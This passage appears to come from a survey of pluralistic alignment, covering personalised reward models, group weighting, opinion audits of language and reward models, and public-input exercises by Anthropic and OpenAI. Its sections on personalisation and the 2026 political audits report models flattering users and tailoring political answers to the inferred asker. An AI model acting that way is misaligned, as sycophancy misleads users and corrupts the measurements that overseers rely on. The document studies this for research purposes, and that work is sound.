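A developer can avoid a compromise between groups by letting the model answer different people differently. A single reward model fitted to everyone can predict a minority's preferences poorly. Suppose 80% of users belong to a group that picks answer A 90% of the time, and the rest belong to a group that picks it 20% of the time. The pooled model predicts 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%, which is 14 points off for the majority and 56 points off for the minority. Li, Lipton and Liu (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove that with two groups the error is always larger for the smaller group, and that the smaller group's error increases as the larger group grows.

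Their remedy gives each user an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the user's tastes. The reward model combines this list with its representation of the text, so its score, r(x, y, u), also depends on the user u. Training adjusts the lists and the reward model together. In the DPO version, the language model itself takes the user's list as an input. The user information could include demographic details or past writing, but an anonymous code for each person is enough. A developer with only a few comparisons from each person can assume that users fall into clusters instead of learning each person's tastes separately.

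Li, Lipton and Liu tested this on a public dataset of human comparisons between summaries, using the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. The personalised reward and language models matched individual raters' preferences better than ordinary ones. Developers could use PRISM and Community Alignment in the same way.

The method also learns a generic list for people it has no data on. InstructGPT's customers would all have received this generic list, because its contractors were different people from its customers. To give users personal lists, a company would have to collect comparisons from the users themselves and keep them linked to their accounts.

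Personalisation also removes a safeguard. If one rater in ten rewards flattery, the other nine outvote that rater in a shared reward model, but a personal reward model has no other raters. OpenAI has reported that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Personalisation could also divide people, for example if two users ask whether an election was fair and each gets an answer that fits what they already believed. Success is usually measured by how well a model predicts or satisfies a person's choices. That measure can't reveal either problem, because a model that flatters someone who enjoys flattery scores well.

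One response is to personalise some qualities and not others. Li, Lipton and Liu accept that it may be reasonable to assume shared preferences about factuality and safety, and give writing style as an example of where people differ. This division seems the right default, although the line between style and safety is not always clear. For example, a model that gives someone the short answers they prefer may leave out a warning against combining two medicines.

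### Shared components and anonymous feedback

Learning each user's full set of preferences takes many comparisons. Reward decomposition needs fewer because it assumes that people weigh the same components differently, as SharedRep does for groups and Freedman's proposed jury does for individuals. A new user only has to answer enough questions to estimate a few weights.

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, showed how to find such components without knowing who made any of the comparisons. Their three-step method, P3L, builds on earlier work that decomposed the rewards of language models.

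1. An encoder turns every option that people compared into a list of numbers. For each comparison, the developer subtracts the rejected option's list from the chosen one's.
2. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the few directions along which these differences vary most. The developer keeps each direction and its opposite, since some people may want more of a quality and others less.
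3. A new user makes some comparisons. The developer gives each direction a weight according to how well it predicts the user's choices, and adds up the weighted directions to get a personal reward.

The weight of direction i is

k_i ∝ exp(average of log σ(w_i · (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected))))

where w_i is the direction, φ is the encoder's list of numbers and the average runs over the user's choices. Suppose the only direction is length, and that "shorter" gives each of a user's choices a probability of 0.8. "Longer" then gives them 0.2. The weights come out at 0.8 and 0.2, which leaves a net pull of 0.6 towards shorter answers. Someone who chose at random would end up with weights that nearly cancel.

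The team tested P3L on simulated control tasks, including one in which simulated users of a car gave different weight to speed, keeping to the right-hand lane and avoiding collisions. P3L predicted new users' choices more accurately than variational preference learning, an earlier method that needs raters' identities and asks every new user a fixed number of questions. It also took much less computation to train and could adapt after any number of questions. These results don't establish that P3L would work for a chatbot, where the qualities that matter are harder to list and people are less consistent than a simulated driver. The earlier work on language models measured only how well the components predicted choices. Kalra and colleagues point out that a reward can predict choices accurately and still produce a model that behaves badly when training maximises it.

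Shirali and colleagues proved that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal which answer has the highest average reward. P3L avoids this limit by learning which qualities people's choices vary on and then having each new user indicate where they stand, rather than estimating an average. A developer who wanted one answer for everybody would still face this limit.

Like any preference data, the comparisons can reveal only differences that were present among the options. Even when the options differ on a concern, it adds little variation if very few raters share it, so it may not get its own direction, and then no choice of weights could represent it.

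Wu and Bodhwani call this kind of adaptation steerable pluralism. They distinguish it from presenting a range of defensible views in one answer, and from giving each answer as often as people in a population would. A chatbot could follow each user's wishes closely without ever showing them that other people think differently. They argue that accurately predicting one person's preferences is not evidence that a system represents a population's disagreements.

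### Choosing the groups and weights

Even the best of these methods needs somebody to decide whose preferences deserve more attention. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, turn that decision into explicit numbers. They consider a developer who uses a language model to predict most people's choices and can afford to check only some of the predictions with the people concerned. Since the predictions are less accurate for some people than for others, the developer has to decide whom to ask. The value of asking person i one more question is roughly

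expected gain in accuracy × w_i × (current accuracy for person i)^(ρ − 1)

The weight w_i is larger for people the developer considers especially important. When ρ is 1, the last factor disappears and the developer improves average accuracy. As ρ falls, the developer gives more priority to people whose preferences the model predicts badly, and a sufficiently negative ρ gives the worst-off rule. A small constant added to the accuracy keeps the formula defined when accuracy is zero. The scale problem in the three-answer example does not arise here, because accuracy has a natural zero.

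The main test used synthetic people and preferences. Ding and colleagues gave double weight to a randomly chosen tenth of the people, which raised that group's share of the total weight from 10% to about 18%, and set ρ at −5. They used correct labels for 20% of the comparisons and a model's predictions for the rest. This recovered 75% to 86% of the accuracy lost by training on predicted labels alone.

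Ding and colleagues prove that some set of weights will meet every group's minimum requirement whenever it is possible to meet them all at once. But the requirements, here the numbers 2 and −5, are inputs to the method rather than findings from the data. They suggest that an educational assistant might give more weight to students who prefer guiding questions to brief answers. That would be a judgement about the purpose of teaching. In Coyne's terms, the developer would be using the students' ratings to extend its own view, even though the students gave every rating honestly.

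An ordinary reward model already weights people by how many comparisons each one supplied. The few crowdworkers who produced most of Anthropic's early data therefore counted far more than the rest, though nobody had decided that they should. Critics could object that setting weights deliberately gives developers too much power to favour one group, but outsiders can at least dispute the weights if they are published.

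They would also need results for each group, because an overall figure can hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer an option. If a model reverses the two figures, it is wrong about both groups, but its overall prediction of 50% is still right. Checking smaller groups would expose more errors like this, until the groups contain too few people to measure reliably.

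## Audits of finished models: whose opinions they express

Researchers can also examine whose opinions a finished model's answers resemble. They need access to the model and a good opinion survey, but not the company's training records. Pollsters have already written the questions, put them to thousands of people and recorded each person's age, income, religion and politics. In this work, a model's "opinion" means a pattern of answers and does not imply that the model believes anything.

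### Turning answers into a score

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set out a method that many later audits follow. They gave each model 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, with lettered options, and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. They then set aside the option to refuse and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Researchers can compare the resulting distribution with the distribution of answers from any group of survey respondents.

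For the comparison, they used the Wasserstein distance, which treats the options as points on a line and measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. With N ordered options,

W = Σ |F_model(k) − F_group(k)|, summed over k = 1, …, N − 1

score = 1 − W/(N − 1)

Here F(k) is the share of answers at option k or an earlier one. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

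Suppose a survey asks people whether they worry about crime a lot, a little or not at all, and a group splits 50–30–20. A model that splits 60–30–10 has running totals of 0.6 and 0.9, against the group's 0.5 and 0.8. The distance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the score is 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.9.

| Model's answers (a lot, a little, not at all) | Distance from the group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.2 | 0.90 |
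| One third each | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 1.3 | 0.35 |

The second row shows a weakness of such scores. A model that spreads its probability evenly across the answers expresses no view but scores higher than one that always gives the group's most common answer. This complicates comparisons of models before and after preference training, because training tends to concentrate probability on one answer.

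### Before and after preference training

Santurkar and colleagues compared the opinions expressed by nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 American demographic groups. Every group was closer to the public as a whole than any of the models was. The table compares OpenAI's davinci, which had only learned to predict text, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback.

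| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

In this study, text-davinci-003 matched liberals best, while the older davinci matched moderates best. People often cite the study as evidence that human feedback moved models towards liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, and in relative terms it did. But the newer model matched liberals less closely than davinci had. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and its answers implied over 99% approval of Joe Biden. On contentious topics, it came close to the most common answer among liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups. Training that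 magnifies a majority would produce this pattern.

AI21's feedback-trained model had much the same profile as the company's earlier models, so feedback does not always have this effect. The companies also described their models incompletely, and the two OpenAI models may have differed in other ways.

The groups whose opinions OpenAI's newer models matched best resemble the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, who were mostly young and had degrees. Santurkar and colleagues note this resemblance but warn against concluding that the contractors caused it, because OpenAI has not published the data or the raters behind its commercial models. Their results give another reason for caution, since people over 65, who were missing from InstructGPT's labeler survey, were a poor match for both the feedback-trained models and the models that had received no feedback.

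Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, applied a similar method to 2,556 questions from international surveys. They tested one Anthropic model, trained with both RLHF and a constitution. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but varied far less than people's answers did. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

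Asking the model how a Russian would respond brought its answers closer to those of Russians, but asking the questions in Russian did not. The change came partly from stereotype. When the model was asked how a Russian would respond, the probability that it called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable rose from 0.8% to 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians had said so.

Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. Most of the human feedback came from North Americans, so more RLHF might have been expected to increase the match with the United States. But the model may already have leaned toward American opinions before RLHF, because most of its pretraining text was in English.

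### Effects across countries and dialects

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested open models at several stages of training. They used 245 survey questions asked in seven countries to measure how much more each model agreed with Americans than with people elsewhere. Between the base Llama 2 model and its chat version, this gap grew from 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. The base model agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans, while the chat version agreed with Americans 3.5 points more. The gaps with Germany and Australia did not change significantly.

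A model can also serve people unequally without expressing any opinion. Ryan and colleagues tested models on transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The models had to guess the word from conversations between American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English. Before further training, models based on Mistral guessed right about 8% of the time for all three groups. In one case, learning to imitate example answers raised accuracy by 29 percentage points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. Later training on preferences had a much smaller effect, so most of this inequality came from the example answers.

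Training also improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested, a benefit the developers had not planned, since they were building English chatbots. About 13% of one set of example answers turned out to be in languages other than English.

### Opinions in a reward model

A chatbot's answers are the product of all its training, so auditing one cannot isolate the comparisons. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the survey method to reward models instead. Elle paired each question q with each possible answer c, collected the scores and turned them into shares:

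share of answer c = exp(r(q, c)) / Σ exp(r(q, c′)), summed over all the options c′

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. This avoids the common problems of chatbots refusing a question or giving an answer that is not on the list.

Elle tested seven open reward models on 493 of the Pew questions and on PRISM. The match varied more between reward models than between demographic groups. On PRISM, the match with all participants together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. Some of this variation may come from how widely each model spreads its scores, since doubling the three scores in the example raises the first share to 87% without changing their order.

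The ranking of groups by how closely the reward models matched their opinions was more stable across models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but 0.3 for ethnic groups. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low.

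This is nearly the reverse of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's feedback-trained chatbots. The reward models may have learned different opinions, but the difference could also come from the scoring method. If a reward model barely distinguishes between the options, its shares are almost even, so it best matches whichever group is most evenly divided.

Elle also tried to steer the reward models towards 180 groups by adding a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with the member's reply. Most models matched the groups better without any of these. Elle writes that steering had almost no statistically significant effects, but also reports significant, very small differences between steered and unsteered models (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15). The prompts evidently changed the scores slightly, but not reliably in the intended direction.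 On a test of stereotypes, steering made two models more likely to reward the stereotyped sentence and one less likely.

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) checked whether nine reward models ranked each pair of chatbot replies in the same order as the PRISM participant who had scored them. The gap between the locations with the highest and lowest agreement ranged from 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points across the models and was statistically significant for eight of them.

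Gaps between religions were larger, up to 16.1 points, but some religions had few participants. The difference between the highest and lowest of many small groups can be large by chance. Two of the reward models shared a base model but were trained on different comparisons, and their location gaps were 8.1 and 5.1 points. This suggests that the comparisons affect the gap, although one pair of models is weak evidence.

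In a second test, language models answered controversial questions as if they were members of each group, and a reward model scored the answers. Answers written as if by Americans scored higher on average than those written as if by people from Latin America, the Middle East or Africa. Li and colleagues suggest that people in richer regions contribute more preference data and that many hired raters live in Asia, which would explain why answers written as if by Asians also scored well, but they had no records of where the raters lived. Because language models wrote the answers, the low scores may also partly reflect how badly the models imitate people from some places.

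Their remedy trains a reward model to give equal scores to answers written for different groups. For one Llama model, this reduced the average gap in agreement between groups from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but its score on a standard test of ordinary chat fell from 91.6 to 81.8. The trade-off is built into the method, because a reward model that gave every answer the same score would treat all groups equally but couldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

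### The political audits of 2026

Newer audits still find that models lean left, but researchers disagree about what this means. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All six leaned left on three questionnaires when they were given no information about who was asking. The researchers then repeated the questions with one added sentence, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

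The table's middle column covers the 500 questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. For the last column, the team took the 30 most divisive questions and asked the models to predict which answer the person wanted to hear.

| Stated identity of the asker | Answers closer to Democrats' than Republicans' | Models say the asker wants the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
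| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that ordinary audits partly measure how models flatter the questioner. When they asked the models to describe the person behind a question that didn't identify its asker, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. The models may therefore have tailored their answers to what such a person would like to hear. Telling them that an academic was asking changed little, as one would expect if they were already answering as if to an academic.

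The large shift for Republicans shows that a single score cannot describe how a model answers everybody, but the evidence about the default asker is weaker. The models' answers moved about eight times as far to the right for a Republican as to the left for a Democrat, but a model whose answers already match Democrats' on three quarters of the questions has less room to move left. A model might also report that the asker wants a certain answer because it would give that answer itself. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that such reports may not reveal what produced the answers. A model could also have treated "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to play that role, although naming a conservative or progressive think tank as the asker's employer produced a similar but smaller pattern.

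If this explanation is right, the raters' influence may be less partisan than it looks. Raters tend to reward agreement, so they could have taught a model to adapt its answers to whoever is asking without teaching it any party's views.

The opinions a model expresses also depend on which questions it is asked. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports tests of 66 models on two sets of Swiss political questions. On Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps voters find a suitable party, the models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and were significantly to the left in 9 of 13 policy areas. On questions from real referendums, they agreed most with two parties of the centre and centre-right, and their agreement with the left fell sharply. Two models voted no regardless of the proposal's political direction.

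The paper's explanation is that models agree with progressive principles but not always with progressive policies once drawbacks and counterarguments appear. People often do the same. But a tendency to answer no would also change a model's apparent politics without reflecting any political view. Earlier audits had also found inconsistencies. For instance, OpenAI's 2022 models were generally liberal but agreed with conservatives on religion.

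Multiple-choice questions are also limited because few people ask a chatbot to choose a survey answer on immigration, while many ask it to explain an immigration law or edit an essay about one. Santurkar and colleagues checked that their results held when they changed the prompt layout and the order of the options, but they left open whether the same leanings would appear in ordinary conversation.

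### Values from before preference training

A model's opinions can match those of a group whose members rated none of its answers. Ryan and colleagues used the reward model for Starling, an open chatbot, to score statements about 181 countries as answers to questions such as which country has the best flag. The resulting ranking correlated with American adults' ratings of some of the same countries in Gallup polls, at 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for the 2023 poll. The comparisons used to train this reward model came from GPT-4, so American views could have reached it through the people who rated GPT-4's answers, through the text that either model learned from, or both.

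The Starling chatbot was trained with this reward model but did not pick up the reward model's ranking of countries. It ranked countries similarly to other models built on Mistral, including ones trained on different comparisons. Ryan and colleagues suggest that if questions like these don't come up during preference training, the chatbot keeps the preferences of its base model.

Reward models inherit preferences too, because developers normally build them from existing language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open reward models on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", with each model scoring every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those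 built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". One developer had trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same comparisons, and the first still gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom" and the second to versions of "Love".

To trace the difference, the team compared the language models directly. As in DPO, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities serves as a reward, in this case one that would turn Gemma into Llama. Very rare words can have extreme ratios, so the team weighted each by the word's average probability:

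½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is the word's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

The team then trained its own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. On another dataset, the two became close after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model, still differed from both after that many. Since the models being compared were trained on the same raters' choices, only the starting model can explain these differences.

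This is strong evidence of inheritance, although one-word answers are a narrow measure of values. The starting models had already learned to follow instructions, so some of the difference could have come from that stage, but the team found the same pattern in versions that had only learned to predict text.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied what happens between pretraining and the use of comparisons. They trained Llama and Qwen models first on example answers and then on comparisons, testing them along the way on 550 questions adapted from PRISM. GPT-4o classified each reply's stance on a topic such as immigration as supportive, opposed or neutral.

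The example answers had a large effect. In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, 72% of the relevant answers were neutral. Training a small Llama model on it raised the probability of a neutral reply about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model became more supportive when trained on Alpaca, a dataset in which 67% of the relevant answers were supportive. Both datasets were built mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

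Bhatia and colleagues describe the later effect of ordinary comparisons as "minimal", but they report some sizeable shifts. On climate change, for instance, support rose by 0.20 with one training method and 0.27 with another. They say the changes are generally smaller because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually take the same position and differ in style.

To test this explanation, the researchers generated pairs of answers that took opposite sides. DPO then moved the model strongly when the preferred answers agreed with its existing leaning, and only partway when they disagreed. The reinforcement-learning method hardly moved it in either direction, and a smaller KL penalty allowed more change. So even when all the raters agree, their influence depends on the answers they saw, the model's initial leaning, and the developer's choice of method and penalty.

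### Designs that can separate the causes

The raters are therefore only one possible explanation for a model's opinions. Others are the text it first learned from, the example answers, a company's written principles and the wording of the audit itself. Each design in the table tests a different explanation.

| Design | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Compare one finished model with many groups | A resemblance, but not its cause |
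| Test a model after each stage of training | The stage at which its answers changed |
| Train different base models on the same comparisons | The effect of the base model |
| Train one base model on different groups' ratings | The effect of the raters |
| Change only the principles that an AI judge applies | The effect of the principles |
| Put the same question to one model in several ways | The effect of the audit's wording |

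Of these, the audits tested written principles the least. Durmus and colleagues studied a model whose constitution included principles meant to encourage non-US perspectives, but the model still gave mostly Western answers. The principles may have failed, or the answers might have been even more Western without them. Finding out would require comparing the model with one trained identically but without those principles.

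The most informative experiment would vary both the raters and the base model. Suppose researchers trained Llama and Gemma on ratings from two groups, and support for some policy came out at 40% and 50% for Llama and at 60% and 70% for Gemma. Changing the raters would then shift support by 10 points, and changing the base model would shift it by 20. If changing the raters affected the results for only one model, that would show that the effect of the ratings depends on the base model. Ali and colleagues came close to this design when they trained seven open models on different groups' ratings, but they measured toxicity and emotional awareness rather than opinions.

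Outsiders can't run these experiments on the most widely used chatbots, because they lack the comparisons and the intermediate versions of the models. Even with Llama 2, which anyone can download, Ryan and colleagues could not tell whether the example answers or the human comparisons had moved the chat version towards American opinion, because Meta had not released the version between those two training stages.

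## Public-input exercises: asking people what models should do

An audit can show whose opinions a model's answers resemble, but it gives the public no say in those answers. Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked people outside the company how their models should behave. Hired raters usually follow a company's instructions, whereas people in these exercises gave their own views. The companies still chose whom to ask, what to ask and what to do with the replies.

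### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic ran its exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) say they believe the exercise produced the first language model trained on principles gathered from the public.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not match by race. The team excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would not skew the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But going by that figure, the filter probably excluded a sizeable part of the public, and chatbots can affect people who know nothing about them.

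Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote on one another's statements. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" People could agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and after 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

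The team then removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. For example, it rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because a constitution cannot give a model the means to report anything. Participants could therefore influence only what this training method could change.

Polis sorts people into groups by how they vote, and here it found two. The researchers ranked each statement by its "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the rates of agreement in the groups:

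consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose group A contains 80% of participants. If 95% of group A and 30% of group B agree with a statement, it has 82% support overall but a consensus score of 0.285. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The cutoff was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution. This rule gives the smaller group something close to a veto, but it gives much less power to a few dozen like-minded people whom the software has placed in a larger group.

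The researchers set the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They thought a document of similar length was less likely to disrupt training. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction to an AI judge. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on the needs of disabled people, and it more often described good behaviour than bad. Participants mostly agreed with one another. On the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues suggest that public input could therefore overcome partisan divides. But few people would vote against respect or honesty, and the researchers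 acknowledge that people who share a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

### The public's model and the standard one

The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same. This isolates the effect of the written principles, which audits of finished models can rarely do.

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
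|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo points) | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | 2 to 3 points higher for every group |

Elo points express how often one model beats another. A gap of 22 points means the higher-rated model wins about 53% of the time, and this difference was barely statistically significant. The score is labeled harmlessness in the paper's text but harmfulness in its table. Disability bias was among the types of bias that fell most, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

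Training a model on principles from a roughly representative sample of Americans did not make its opinions more representative of Americans. Both models came closest to liberals on the survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used, and the model trained on the public's principles matched every political group slightly less well. Huang and colleagues think that its principles about impartiality led it to decline more of the questions. If people want a chatbot to stay out of politics, declining these questions is a success, and how closely a model's answers match public opinion is a poor test of whether it follows the public's wishes.

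The public's model gave fuller answers to questions that evidence can settle. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while the standard model declined to answer.

The public had no influence over much of the training. Both models learned helpfulness from the same human feedback, and paid raters from Surge AI, not the participants, judged the results. The team had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. Participants also did not say which principle should take priority when two conflict, which left the choice to the model.

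For Claude 3, Anthropic added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, which it said came from this research. This is the exercise's only known effect on the company's products. Anthropic treats its longer 2026 constitution, written by its staff, as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had selected because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer, and ranked four answers to each. Three answers reflected different opinions about how to reply, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

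Participants did not read OpenAI's Model Spec. To compare their views with it, the researchers had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

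The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec is open to interpretation and that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences. The model might therefore have ranked the answers much as people did even without the Spec. Repeating the test that way would show how much difference the Spec made. The figure also depends on the mix of prompts, since more questions about sex or politics would probably have lowered it.

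OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. Only the researcher noticed that people wanted the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, the second method doesn't scale to a much larger group, because one person cannot read all the responses.

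Neither method included going back to the participants, which OpenAI lists as a limit of the study because its interpretation may not match what they meant. Someone who ranks a persuasive political speech first may think it is well written without wanting a rule that allows such speeches. OpenAI also says that the sample was small and biased by the need to read English, and that participants judged answers without weighing wider consequences. For instance, they could approve of erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional dependence on a chatbot.

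### What OpenAI accepted and rejected

OpenAI's staff decided which proposals to adopt, weighing participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks the survey could not measure. The company said it was less likely to change rules near the top of the Spec's chain of command.

*Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, describes the outcome. One accepted change clarified that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the party, politician or campaign, as long as the content does not exploit particular people's characteristics to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted content tailored to narrower audiences, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share of participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI deferred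 until it had done more work on safeguards.

In October 2025, less than two months after the study appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for verified adults. Nolan (2025) points out in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* that the company was then facing scrutiny over how its chatbot could affect users. Altman told critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The announcement gave many participants what they had asked for, but OwnYourAI notes that OpenAI already held the same view, so the survey may have made no difference.

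OpenAI's 2026 rules for campaigns still prohibit political targeting through individualised or segmented messages, even if a person reviews each message before it goes out.

### Criteria written by participants

In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers returned to the survey and released a dataset meant to show why participants had preferred one answer to another (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). After ranking the answers, each participant had rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add others. Language models then filtered out unclear or irrelevant entries, leaving 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

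Some criteria conflict with each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary, and another is that it should explain the Islamic context. The full dataset includes both. A shorter version includes up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt, and for this prompt it omits the one about Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

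To test the criteria, the team asked 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the answer that better satisfied the criteria in a little over 60% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The criteria predicted the group's average ranking better than individual rankings, matching the average on about 75% of pairs.

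GPT-5 models typically met about two of the four criteria in the shorter version. This is lower than the 80% agreement with the Spec, but the two figures measure different things. An answer can be the best of four and still leave out half of what people wanted. Hitzig and colleagues don't think a higher score is always better, since participants' criteria may conflict with safety or intellectual freedom. They suggest the data could be useful for controlled training experiments but do not report training a model on it.

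### What people write in their own words

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, studied answers to an open-ended question in the PRISM survey. The survey asked all 1,500 participants to imagine instructing an AI and describe in two to five sentences how it should behave. The replies averaged 40 words.

One researcher read every reply and recorded whether the respondent favoured, opposed or had mixed feelings about each of about 50 values, most of them from an existing list. A second person independently coded a tenth of the replies. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The percentages below are therefore approximate.

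| Quality | Share of people who mentioned it | In favour | Mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Influencing users or showing bias | 19% | 4% | 2% | 94% |
| Seeming human | 15% | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Safety guardrails | 11% | 65% | 11% | 23% |

Every other value was requested by fewer than a quarter of participants. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that different people want different things, but the figures reflect what came to mind more than what people want. Participants rated factual accuracy as very important when the same survey asked about it directly, so many of the 51% who didn't mention truthfulness probably took it for granted.

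Participants meant different things when they asked for truth. Some wanted expert consensus, others wanted every side of an argument so they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted facts they thought political correctness suppressed. These requests could require three different answers to a question about vaccines or immigration. Complaints about bias also conflicted, with some participants objecting to a "woke/liberal" viewpoint and others to a "white male eurocentric" one.

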